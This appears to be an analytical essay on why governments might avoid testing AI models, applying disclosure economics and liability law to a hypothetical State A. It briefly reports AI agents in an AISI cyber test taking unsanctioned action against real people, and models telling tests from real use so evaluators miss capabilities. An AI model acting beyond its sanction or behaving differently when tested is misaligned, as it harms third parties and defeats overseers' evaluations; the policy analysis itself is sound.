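# Strategic ignorance by states that decline to run AI safety tests

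## What does it mean for a state to choose not to test an AI model?

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to obtain information that one could reasonably get, because having it would bring unwelcome consequences. Most research on it concerns individuals and firms, such as people at risk of a hereditary disease who decline a genetic test. Governments can behave in the same way. If a government tests an AI model and finds that it can help a hacker break into a hospital's network, the government may have to report that finding to other governments or explain it to a court, and someone may leak it to the press. If the government doesn't run the test, it has no finding to disclose.

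### Safety tests and the bodies that run them

A safety test is a structured trial to find dangers in what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. "Evaluation" is a broader term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from over 30 countries, uses it for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or likely impact, before or after release.

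A model's capability is what it can do, which testers measure by setting tasks and counting successes. Its propensity is what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to wipe a company's records but never do so unless asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats propensities as evidence of how likely a capability is to cause harm, and describes the science of measuring both as immature. Testers also use red-teaming, a search for inputs that bring out behaviour the developer tried to prevent, and uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without.

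Some governments have their own institute for testing AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is able to do, including what the safeguards would normally block.

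An intelligence agency can also do the testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an American executive order issued in June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models are capable enough to need special handling. By August, the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

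A government can also pay an outside body to run the test. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for government, has the skills. Its study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans at offensive cyber operations. The cheapest option is to ask the developer to run the test and send in the result, but the government then depends on the developer's account of it.

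### What an adverse result looks like

An adverse result is a test result showing that a model is more dangerous than people had assumed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from spring 2026, gives a clear example. AISI tested the model, made by the American company Anthropic, on a cyber range it had built, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. An attacker had to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

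AISI noted that the range had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the result did not show whether it could attack a well-defended system. But a newer version of the same model then finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to finish. A government that has tested a model once therefore has to decide again whether to test it each time the developer updates it, even if the name stays the same.

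A dangerous test result is stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. If a model breaks into a network, it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may not have found a way to draw the ability out. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one common class of software flaw in an early benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. A failure under skilled testers should still lower one's estimate of the danger somewhat. But a government that decides to test risks a lasting bad result for, at best, a provisional good one.

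### Three conditions for strategic ignorance

States fail to learn most of what they could learn, and nearly all of that ignorance is innocent. Economists who study individuals have also had to distinguish innocent ignorance from deliberate avoidance. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts avoidance as "active" only if the person knows that the information is available, and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if it were free. The second condition is needed because a price makes the person's motive harder to identify. Someone who forgoes an expensive medical test may want to avoid the bill, the possible news, or both, and can cite the bill to justify a decision made for other reasons.

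No serious test of an AI model is free, so a definition for states has to allow for some cost. A state is strategically ignorant about a model if three conditions hold:

1. The test was feasible. The state knew that such a test existed, and it had, or could readily get, the skill, the equipment and the access to the model.
2. The cost was acceptable. The money, staff time and delay were in line with what the state pays for comparable information.
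3. The state declined because of what having the result would entail, for instance a report to other states, a penalty, a lawsuit, or pressure to act.

The third condition concerns the state's reasons for not testing, which officials seldom write down. It helps to ask whether the state would have run the test if knowing the result carried no consequences. If so, those consequences explain why it didn't. Avoiding them need not have been the only motive, as long as it was decisive.

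Much of the literature that Golman and colleagues review concerns a different motive for avoiding information, the unpleasantness of bad news, as with investors who stop looking at their portfolios when the market falls. Ministers may feel that too, but strategic ignorance, as the term is used here, doesn't require it. A government could calmly decide that it is better off without the test result.

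Governments have made similar choices outside AI. *Migration Control and Strategies of Knowledge Production* (Boswell and Chabal, 2023) distinguishes ignorance by omission, strategic ignorance, and ignorance that observers ascribe to a state. It is the opening chapter of *States of Ignorance*, a study of France, Germany and Britain which found that these states were keen to remain ignorant about their unauthorised migrants. This is evidence that a modern state may prefer not to know about something within its own borders, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where much of the pressure would come from other governments.

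### Four things it is easily confused with

**Concealment.** State B runs a cyber test, learns that the model can take over a network, classifies the result and tells nobody abroad. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal the models, data and evaluation standards they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. Outsiders see no result from State B or from a state that never tested, but only State B has a finding it can use to quietly repair its own systems. It also has a file that may surface later and prove what it knew.

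**A weak test.** State C instructs its institute to give the model a short quiz on security terms, without access to any tools, and publishes the model's low score. Its motive may be the same as that of a state that declines to test, and it learns about as little. But the published score also reassures people, which arguably does more harm than having no result. Intent is hard to prove here because honest tests are often weak too. Sperisen and colleagues note that realistic tests, with live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, are much more complex and expensive to build. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a tester who is trying to find a dangerous capability can miss it.

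**Incapacity.** State D has no institute, and the foreign company that built the model refuses to give it access, so the first condition fails. Even a rich state can lack access. The American order, for example, sets up a framework that developers can choose whether to join, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026. A harder case is a government that keeps its institute small, or never asks for a right of access, so that it can plead incapacity later. That government did have a choice, but made it earlier, so the three conditions apply to its decision about the budget or the legal power.

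**Indifference.** State E could run the test, but its ministers think AI-assisted hacking is the banks' problem and spend the money on flood defences. In Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?*, the behavioural scientist Jane Risen says there are endless things she does not know but would not mind knowing, and she does not count this as avoidance. In her experiments, she offers people free information and asks whether they want it. Suppose an ally similarly offered State E a finished test report at no charge. State E would accept it, though it might not read it, whereas a strategically ignorant state would ask the ally not to send it.

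### How a result can escape

Having a test result does a state little harm if it can be sure of keeping the result secret, but it rarely can. A treaty body might ask every member for the test results it holds. A member with a bad result must then hand it over, refuse, or lie, while a member that has not tested can truthfully say it has none. Others may still read that reply as bad news, a process economists call unraveling.

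Courts can order a party to a lawsuit to produce its documents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that this gives companies a perverse incentive not to document dangers unless a rule requires it, and that lawyers commonly advise against putting dangers in writing. Governments can plead national security more readily than companies can, so courts can probably force less disclosure from governments.

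A legislature can summon officials and demand documents. In October 2026, US senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to test AI models more rigorously (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Legislators who press for tests may well ask afterwards what the tests found.

Governments also share findings with allies. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings. Once a government shares a finding, the ally holds it too, subject to the ally's own laws and politics.

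Testing also risks leaks because it involves many people. The American taskforce that coordinates such work drew on more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warned that people who find a dangerous capability and have no trusted channel for reporting it may go public too early, alerting those who would misuse it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests in July 2026 had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This counts against the idea that every government avoids embarrassing findings. But the case is unusual, because the people and organisations affected might have discovered the incident themselves.

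### State A, and two kinds of duty

Suppose a company in State A is about to release a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time. State A must decide whether to run one test, which measures how much the model can help with cyberattacks. Its institute has a cyber range similar to the British one and staff who know how to use it, and the company has supplied a copy of the model without safeguards. The test is feasible and its cost is modest, so if State A declines to run it, the only open question is why it did so.

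An adverse result would let State A warn the operators of its power grid and hospitals, and press the company to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. But the result could also cause trouble for State A, because other governments might demand limits on the model or bar it from their markets, and victims of a later attack might ask why the release went ahead.

How State A weighs these considerations depends heavily on whether it has a duty to report what is known or a duty to test. A duty to report requires it to hand over any results it has, but not to produce any, so it can skip the test, report nothing and still comply fully. If it has a duty to test, it must run specified tests whatever they may show, and it is in breach if the results are missing.

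*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal for developers to share safety information, concedes that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. This is a conjecture about incentives, and whether any company acts on them is an empirical question.

California already has a rule of the first kind for companies. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply only to incidents that a developer has noticed. The same paper notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two incidents the company reported. Such partial coverage may have ordinary causes, but a reporting deadline does nothing to increase it.

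A duty to test has its own problems. If the rule does not specify how thorough the tests must be, State C's quiz satisfies it. If it ignores whether a state has access to the model, State D breaches it without having chosen to. And if it does not require states to report their results, a state can still test and keep the results secret, as State B did.

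## Why can a duty to report results stop a state from testing?

If State A has to report only what it knows, it can comply by not testing and so having nothing to report. Whether that leaves it better off depends on what other governments infer when it reports nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly through the case of a firm selling a product to buyers who cannot see how good it is. State A is like the firm, with the governments that might respond to its test results as the buyers.

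### How silence gives a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller who knows that a product is poor can profit by saying nothing. In his example, each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number but the buyers don't. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to state the true number.

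In unraveling, every party except the worst-placed one ends up disclosing. Golding (1982) traces this step by step for a market with many firms in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and no firm discloses anything. Buyers then pay for average quality, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The firms still silent average 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 discloses too. The next cut-off is 0.125, and so on until only the worst firm is silent and buyers know which one it is.

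If voluntary disclosure worked perfectly among governments, a duty to report would add almost nothing. Suppose every government had tested its leading model for cyber capabilities and all of them knew this. The government with the safest model would publish its result, the next safest would follow, and the others would soon assume the worst about any government that published nothing.

Grossman's argument requires that disclosure is free, that buyers can check what the seller discloses, that the seller cannot lie, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Governments that test AI models meet these conditions poorly. A published test may show attackers what to try, and other governments cannot easily check a result without access to the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't rule it out, so even a good result is hard to prove. A result also goes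 out of date when the developer updates the model. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies parties who hold accurate but ageing observations of something that keeps changing. If certifying an observation costs anything, those with fresh observations certify them and those with stale ones stay silent.

For State A, though, the argument's weakest assumption is that the audience knows the party is informed. A government that hasn't tested has no results to disclose, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from one that has tested and is hiding the results.

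### What happens when some parties really don't know

Golding's second model shows the effect of this doubt. Every firm tests its product, but some tests are inconclusive, and those firms label the product "quality unknown". A firm with a bad result can use the same label. Golding says that such a firm can always claim it never ran the test, and that buyers and governments are unlikely to catch it. Buyers know that the label covers both kinds of firm, so they mark the product down, but not to the value of the worst product.

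Every firm whose known quality is below some trigger therefore hides it. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, solving Golding's equation gives a trigger of √p/(1 + √p), where p is the share of tests that are inconclusive. If p is zero, the trigger is zero and unraveling is complete. If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, firms in the bottom third of the quality range stay silent. Even if only one test in a hundred is inconclusive, firms in the bottom 9 percent stay silent.

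This explains how a party can get away with hiding a bad result, but not why it would decline to test, because testing happens automatically in this model. Explaining strategic ignorance requires a model in which the party chooses whether to test.

### A model in which firms choose whether to test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built such a model. Each firm makes a different product, which will cause a buyer some expected harm, h. At the start nobody knows h for any particular product, although everyone knows how likely each level of harm is. A firm can learn its own h by paying a testing cost, k, which differs from firm to firm, and it can then prove the result to buyers. Buyers can't see whether a firm has tested or what a test would have cost it. They buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect.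 In the basic version, the firm pays no compensation if harm occurs. (A negligence rule would leave the model's results unchanged, but strict liability would alter them, as the next section explains.)

A firm makes profit π(h) when buyers believe that the harm is h, and this profit falls as h rises. The symbol E denotes an average over all possible levels of harm.

Suppose first that disclosure is mandatory, so a firm that tests must reveal what it finds. On average it will earn E(π(h)). A firm that doesn't test says nothing, and buyers, who trust firms to obey the rule, correctly infer that it doesn't know its own h. They expect average harm, and the firm earns π(E(h)). To the firm, information is worth the difference:

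E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

The firm tests if k is no larger than this amount. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the amount is always positive, and their reason matters for State A. A firm that has tested could raise its price after good news and lower it after bad news, by just enough to sell the same quantity as an untested firm. Its average revenue would then be the same as the untested firm's. Because it is free to choose a more profitable price than that, it can do better. A duty to report therefore never makes a firm in this model turn down a free test. (Matthews and Postlewaite had examined the acquisition and disclosure of information when acquiring it costs nothing in 1985, as Polinsky and Shavell note.)

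Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary, and firms reveal good results and hide bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested, so they expect the average harm given no disclosure, which Polinsky and Shavell write as E(h|N). This is higher than E(h), because some silent firms are hiding bad results. A firm therefore reveals its result only if h is below E(h|N). The value of information is now the extra profit from revealing a good result, π(h) − π(E(h|N)), averaged over all possible results, with hidden results counted as zero.

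Information is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. The firm expects higher profits if it tests, because it can hide a bad result, and lower profits if it doesn't, because buyers suspect it of hiding one.

A numerical example in the paper's appendix shows both effects. Nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75. Testing costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 0.325 on average before the cost of the test, and a firm that doesn't test earns 0.15. The difference of 0.175 is less than the cost of even the cheaper test, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests earns about 0.346 before the cost of the test, and a firm that doesn't earns about 0.129. The difference is now almost 0.22,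 so the firms with the cheaper test run it.

Others had already observed that firms gather more information when they may keep the results to themselves, but Polinsky and Shavell added that this can make society better off. In the example, total welfare is 0.163 under voluntary disclosure and 0.15 under mandatory disclosure. Mandatory disclosure can also be the better rule. If the lower harm instead has a probability of 0.8, the same half of the firms test under either rule, so voluntary disclosure produces no extra information and only lets firms hide bad results. Welfare is then 0.70 under voluntary disclosure and 0.79 under mandatory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

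The welfare result may not carry over to AI. Voluntary disclosure helps in the paper's model because extra testing brings buyers more good news, so they buy products they would otherwise have avoided. Bad news stays hidden and helps nobody in that model, but it is the news that matters most when an AI model is dangerous. On the other hand, a firm in the paper's model cannot make its product safer after a bad result, whereas State A could use a hidden result to warn its power grid operators.

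### Who can find out what a party knows?

The comparison depends on two assumptions that Polinsky and Shavell put in footnotes. The first is that the government can sometimes discover that a firm has a result, since it couldn't otherwise enforce a duty to report. The second is that a firm that hasn't tested can't prove it, because no auditor could establish that a firm has no information. Under voluntary disclosure, such a firm would like to prove it so that buyers would stop suspecting it of hiding a bad result.

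They admit that these assumptions are in some tension, because if the government can find out what a firm knows, an auditor might be able to as well. They answer that a government, unlike a private auditor, can compel people to testify under oath and demand documents under threat of criminal sanctions.

Other governments have no such powers over State A. They would have to rely on leaks, allies with access to the result, and their own spies, so State A would have a fair chance of breaking a duty to report without being caught. It would also struggle to prove that it had never tested. It could open its institute's files to inspectors, but they would still wonder whether its intelligence agency had run tests.

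Both points reduce the difference between the two rules. If other governments doubt that State A obeys a duty to report, they will treat its silence much as they would if reporting were voluntary. The duty discourages testing most when State A intends to obey it and the others believe that it will. State A then cannot hide a bad result, and if it stays silent, the others will believe that it has none to report. The states that take their obligations most seriously therefore have the strongest reason not to test.

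### State A works out whether to test

The numbers in this example of State A's decision are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the new model is dangerous, and the test costs 1. If the model is dangerous, State A gains 60 from finding out in time to protect its networks before an attack.

If State A reports an adverse result, other governments impose restrictions that amount to a penalty of 100 (the "penalty after a report"). If it reports a good result, they do nothing. If they believe that State A has not tested, they take some precautions against an undetected danger, which amount to a penalty of 5 (the "penalty without a report").

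If State A obeys a duty to report its results, testing brings an expected benefit of 0.2 × 60 = 12, a test cost of 1, and an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The total is 12 − 1 − 20 = −9. Not testing brings −5, so State A doesn't test.

Next, suppose that reporting is voluntary and that other governments read silence as proof of danger, as Grossman's buyers would. State A still gets −9 from testing, because it publishes a good result and suffers the full penalty after a bad one whether it publishes or not. But it now gets −100 if it doesn't test, so it tests.

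Finally, suppose that State A has no duty to report, publishes nothing, and always loses 5 for its silence. A bad result can still leak, with probability e. Testing yields 12 − 1 − 5 = 6, minus the expected loss from a leak. A leak raises the penalty from 5 to 100, and the chance that a test gives a bad result that then leaks is 0.2e, so the expected loss is 95 × 0.2e = 19e. Testing therefore yields 6 − 19e, which is better than the −5 from not testing as long as e is below 11/19, or about 58 percent.

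| Rule | Cost of silence | If State A tests | If it doesn't test | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report, which State A obeys | 5 | −9 | −5 | Doesn't test |
| Voluntary reporting | 100 | −9 | −100 | Tests |
| No reporting | 5 | 6 − 19e | −5 | Tests if e is below about 58% |

State A would do even better in the third case if it published good results and hid bad ones. It would avoid the loss from silence whenever the results were good, so testing would bring 10 − 19e, which is better than not testing as long as e is below about 79 percent. Other governments might start to suspect a silent state, but that would hurt State A more if it hadn't tested than if it had, which would strengthen the case for testing. When e is 1, testing brings −9, the same as under the duty to report, because the duty has the same effect as a certain leak for a state that obeys it.

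In the first case, State A would refuse even a free test, because testing would bring −8, which is worse than the −5 from not testing. Somebody would have to pay State A more than 3 to run it. Refusing free information meets the strictest standard in Golman and colleagues' definition of active avoidance.

State A would test despite the duty if the penalty without a report rose above 9. If that penalty stayed at 5, State A would test only if the penalty after a report fell below 80 or early warning became worth more than 80. If other governments still took precautions after a good report, and these lowered State A's payoff by 2, its payoff from testing under the duty would fall from −9 to −10.6.

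### When other governments punish proof more than suspicion

Under a duty to report, State A tests if

pB − c > pR − U

where p is the chance of danger, B is the value of learning of it in time, c is the cost of the test, R is the penalty after a report, and U is the penalty without one. The left side is what the test is worth to State A for its own use, here 11. The right side is how much more State A can expect to suffer if it tests and reports than if it remains merely suspect, here 20 − 5 = 15.

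Now suppose that other governments respond in strict proportion to the danger they perceive. State A loses 100 if they have proof of danger, so it loses 20 if they think danger is 20 percent likely. The right side of the condition is then zero, and the duty to report does not affect the decision. State A runs the test because the benefit of 12 exceeds the cost of 1.

Before a test is run, the belief an observer will hold afterwards must, on average, equal the belief the observer holds now. If State A must reveal every result, testing therefore cannot make it look better or worse on average, only more clearly safe or more clearly dangerous. When the observer's response is proportional to belief, the possible gains and losses cancel out. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) applies this reasoning to a party that wants to influence a decision maker. In its model, the party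 values information only for its effect on the decision maker, so it doesn't pay for a test whose results it must reveal.

Real responses may not be proportional, and Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, give the exact condition for that case. Consider a firm whose product is good with probability q. If it must report every result, it will be willing to pay for a sufficiently cheap test only if its profit when buyers hold the belief q is less than q times its profit when they are certain that the product is good. (They set profit at zero when buyers know that the product is bad.)

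State A does not meet this condition. Measured from the worst outcome, it gains 100 if it proves that the model is safe. Since an untested model is safe with probability 0.8, other governments would have to give State A less than 80 for an untested model, but they give 95. State A already gets most of the benefit of a clean result without testing, so it has little to gain from a good result and much to lose from a bad one. Unlike the firm, State A also has its own use for the information, so it would still test if they gave it somewhat more than 80, but only up to 91.

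Firms and states differ here because a firm with bad news can cut its price and keep some of its customers, while State A has no obvious equivalent. In Polinsky and Shavell's proof, the option to cut its price is why a firm never loses by learning more. State A can promise to restrict the model, but it cannot count on other governments to reduce the penalty in return.

Governments may plausibly punish proof of a danger more than suspicion of one. Suspicion based on a lack of testing applies to many states at once, and few governments would restrict trade with all of them. A report singles out one state and gives ministers elsewhere a fact they can use to justify a ban. But governments can also react strongly to a danger they fear someone is concealing, as the outbreak model discussed later allows. The economic theory shows that the difference between these reactions matters, but evidence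 is needed to establish which is stronger.

### Can voluntary reporting cause too much testing?

More testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information before a sale. A seller who can publish good results and withhold bad ones may pay for an inspection just to get a better price, even if nobody can use the information. Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know, but that buyers may need to be free to keep silent, because otherwise they won't acquire information that would benefit society. Golding had earlier found that firms never test too little under voluntary disclosure and may test too much.

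When silence carries a penalty of 100, State A would spend up to 92 on a test that is worth only 12 to it, for a chance to clear its name. If governments treat silence as guilt, states might therefore waste a great deal of skilled labour on tests done mainly to produce a certificate. The waste would be smaller than these figures suggest if other countries also benefited from the result, since the 12 counts only State A's gain.

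Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out that Shavell's case for a duty to report requires the seller to have all the bargaining power, so that buyers pay the full value of what they learn. If an inspection finds a fault that a buyer can repair, the price reflects the possibility of repair. Other governments, however, impose a loss of 100 on State A for a useful warning instead of rewarding it. Under a duty to report, State A would skip some worthwhile tests unless the others rewarded it for the use they could make of its findings.

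Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, also drop the assumption that seller and buyer start out equally ignorant. Their example is a woman who has lived in a house for ten years, suspects that there is water under its foundations, and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the law requires her to show the surveyor's report to a buyer, and she expects the report to be bad, she does better not to hire one and to pass for an ordinary seller who never thought to check. An owner who is confident that the ground is dry hires a surveyor to set herself apart from sellers who suspect a problem. The duty to disclose therefore leads to inspections of houses whose owners expect no faults, which is the wrong result when inspections are meant to find faults and repair them.

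State A may also have private suspicions about the model, perhaps because its officials have talked to the company's engineers or watched an early version at work. Suppose other governments still penalize silence by 5, whatever State A believes. With the numbers used earlier, State A tests under a duty to report only if it puts the chance of danger below 10 percent. At 5 percent, testing brings −3, which is better than the −5 for silence. At 40 percent, testing brings −17, so State A refuses to test when testing is most needed.

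Other governments could work out that if only the confident states test, an untested state is more worrying than they had thought. They should then raise the penalty for having no report. If they raised it to 9, states that put the danger at up to 20 percent would test, and if they raised it above 41, every state would, however bad the news it expected. This is the same unraveling as before, applied to the decision to test.

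It may stop early, however. In Bar-Gill and Porat's model, the same rule can lead to more than one stable outcome. If few sellers investigate, buyers aren't alarmed by a seller who hasn't and still pay her a good price, so most sellers have little reason to investigate. Once nearly all sellers investigate, buyers become very suspicious of the few who don't, which keeps nearly everyone investigating. The same could be true of governments. The penalty for having no report is likely to be low while most countries have no institute capable of testing a frontier model, and it could rise if testing became normal.

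In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, a duty to disclose is better than voluntary disclosure even when the seller's knowledge is private, because only the buyer can make repairs, and under the voluntary rule the buyer never hears about the faults. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can make repairs before the sale, or if the buyer can take precautions on suspicion alone. State A can do the equivalent of making repairs, which favours letting it test in private. But it can't repair networks in other countries, and their operators may not know that repairs are needed.

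They also analyse a compromise in which the seller must disclose what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. This encourages more investigation than disclosure before the sale does, but less than a right to silence. For a government, the nearest equivalent is a report due some time after the test, when State A has had a chance to act on the result. They also warn that a voluntary rule becomes mandatory if a buyer may ask "did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. A treaty that left reporting to each state's discretion would have the same problem if members could question one another directly.

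### Why heavier penalties for hiding results may not help

The calculation for State A assumed that it would obey the duty to report. If it might not, a penalty for hiding results would make concealment riskier, but the state could avoid that penalty by not testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists both "not running relevant tests" and "not reporting key results" among the ways an AI company could evade scrutiny.

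Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, examined a seller who must pay damages if someone later discovers that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Dye notes that the seller can avoid liability either by disclosing whatever he learns or by not learning it. Surprisingly, even when Dye holds fixed the chance that the seller is informed, the seller discloses less often as the damages rise or detection becomes more likely.

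Dye explains why in a 2015 working paper of the same title. Damages go to the buyer, so a buyer who meets a silent seller knows he may be compensated later and is willing to pay more now. This makes silence more profitable, and more sellers choose it. The effect depends on damages being proportional to the buyer's overpayment, and on expected damages being smaller than the overpayment. It probably doesn't carry over to governments, which seldom compensate one another for withholding information. Without compensation, other governments have no reason to treat a silent state more generously.

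The model of Dahm and colleagues is closer to State A's situation because the penalty is a fine, not a payment to the buyer. In their model, a higher fine always reduces concealment, but it also reduces testing. They also note that when inspectors look for a problem and find nothing, the public becomes more confident in the product, even if the firm never tested it. Visits by international AI inspectors could similarly lower the penalty State A faces when it reports nothing, making it easier for State A not to test.

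Suppose State A publishes good results, hides bad ones, and faces a penalty of 5 if it reports nothing. Suppose also that a hidden result comes out half the time. Without a fine, testing brings 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, so State A tests. If there is a fine for any hidden result that comes out, State A still tests and hides bad results as long as the fine is below 55. Above 55, it does better not to test at all. It would rather report a bad result than hide it only if the fine is at least 95, and by then it has already stopped testing. No fine makes it both test and report unless the penalty for reporting nothing also rises above 9.

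Most of the examples that Dahm and colleagues explored suggest that enforcing disclosure rules improves welfare. But they also construct one in which the best fine is lower than the largest possible fine. The same policy has to cover several markets in that example, and strict enforcement would end testing in one of them, where selective reports are better than none. A uniform international penalty could have the same problem, because governments differ in how much they have to lose from a bad report.

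Xu and Suen find that stricter rules against hiding evidence can even increase concealment. Under stricter rules, parties investigate less, so the audience assumes that a silent party probably knows nothing and treats silence more leniently. This makes a party with bad news more tempted to hide it. In some cases, that temptation outweighs the deterrent effect of the stricter rules, and parties become both less informed and less honest.

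Another country may also be able to test the model. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that when others might disclose, an informed party is more inclined to disclose if concealment is costly, but less inclined if disclosure is costly. A fine for hiding results is a cost of concealment, while a penalty after a report works more like a cost of disclosure, so a second testing country could make State A either more or less likely to report. It would also give State A less reason to test, because in Xu and Suen's model a party that expects another to supply evidence has less influence over what the audience believes, and therefore spends less on finding out.

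## How does liability law reward a firm for not testing?

A firm can have a reason not to test even if no rule makes it report its results. People injured by its product can sue for compensation under tort law, and a test that revealed the danger may give them proof they would otherwise lack. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts had made it rational for manufacturers to stay ignorant of the long-term harm their products might do.

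### Immunity for ignorance, penalty for knowledge

Suppose a woman works with a solvent for years and develops cancer two decades later. To win compensation, she must show that the solvent more likely than not caused her illness. Courts differ over what evidence is good enough, but according to Wagner they all require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness. If nobody has done the research, she loses, even if the manufacturer was careless.

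The manufacturer could do the research more easily than anyone else. It knows what the product contains, which trade-secret law often lets it hide, and it knows how people use the product and what they complain about. It can change the design before the product goes on sale and pass the cost of testing on to its customers. The injured woman can do none of this, and even the US government's toxicology programme took six to eight years to study a single substance. Yet the courts expect her to produce the proof. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore expect to escape most claims, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

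If a manufacturer tests its product and finds a hazard, it creates evidence that an injured person's lawyers can use. Wagner calls this the "penalty for knowledge". Some American states soften it with a "state-of-the-art" defence, which protects a manufacturer that did all the testing that was scientifically possible at the time and still missed the danger. But injured people can often sue in a state without the defence, and a manufacturer can't be sure how much testing will satisfy a court. New Jersey's supreme court allowed the defence in a drug case in 1984 and refused it in an asbestos case in 1986. A manufacturer whose tests fall slightly short loses the defence, and its opponents can still use whatever the tests found.

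If damages were proportional to the probability that a product caused an illness, a victim with weak evidence would still receive something. But Wagner warned that this rule could give firms even more reason not to test, because only firms with no test results at all could be sure of paying nothing.

American chemical regulation also discouraged firms from testing. It required them to report evidence of a substantial risk, and a firm that did so could expect the regulator to demand more tests or limit sales. A firm that had never tested would probably escape the regulator's attention.

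Wagner's argument applies to harm that appears late and could have many causes. If a product burns the skin at once, the victim can show what happened without any research by the manufacturer. The same is true of a disease that only one substance causes, such as asbestosis. Harm from an AI model may be easy to detect but hard to trace to the model. A hospital usually discovers that someone has attacked its network, but it may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used.

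### Uncertainty that testing could remove

Scientists cannot answer some questions about a chemical. Wagner calls these questions "trans-scientific", a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Most experiments on people would also be unethical, and nobody knows exactly how far results from animals apply to people.

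Other uncertainty is "preventable", meaning that a reasonable test would remove it but nobody has run one. In 1984, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 laboratory tests for the main long-term hazards of a chemical. Eleven could be enough for a substance that reaches people in only a few ways, and one or two could provide a first screening. The results are often accurate only to within several orders of magnitude, but they can separate serious hazards from minor ones. By 1996, testing whether a chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million.

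Courts made injured people bear the consequences of uncertainty, whether or not the manufacturer could have prevented it. Wagner objects mainly to the cases where an affordable test would have settled the question, because the courts then let the manufacturer profit from uncertainty it could have removed. Where nobody could have known the answer, the manufacturer had not chosen ignorance.

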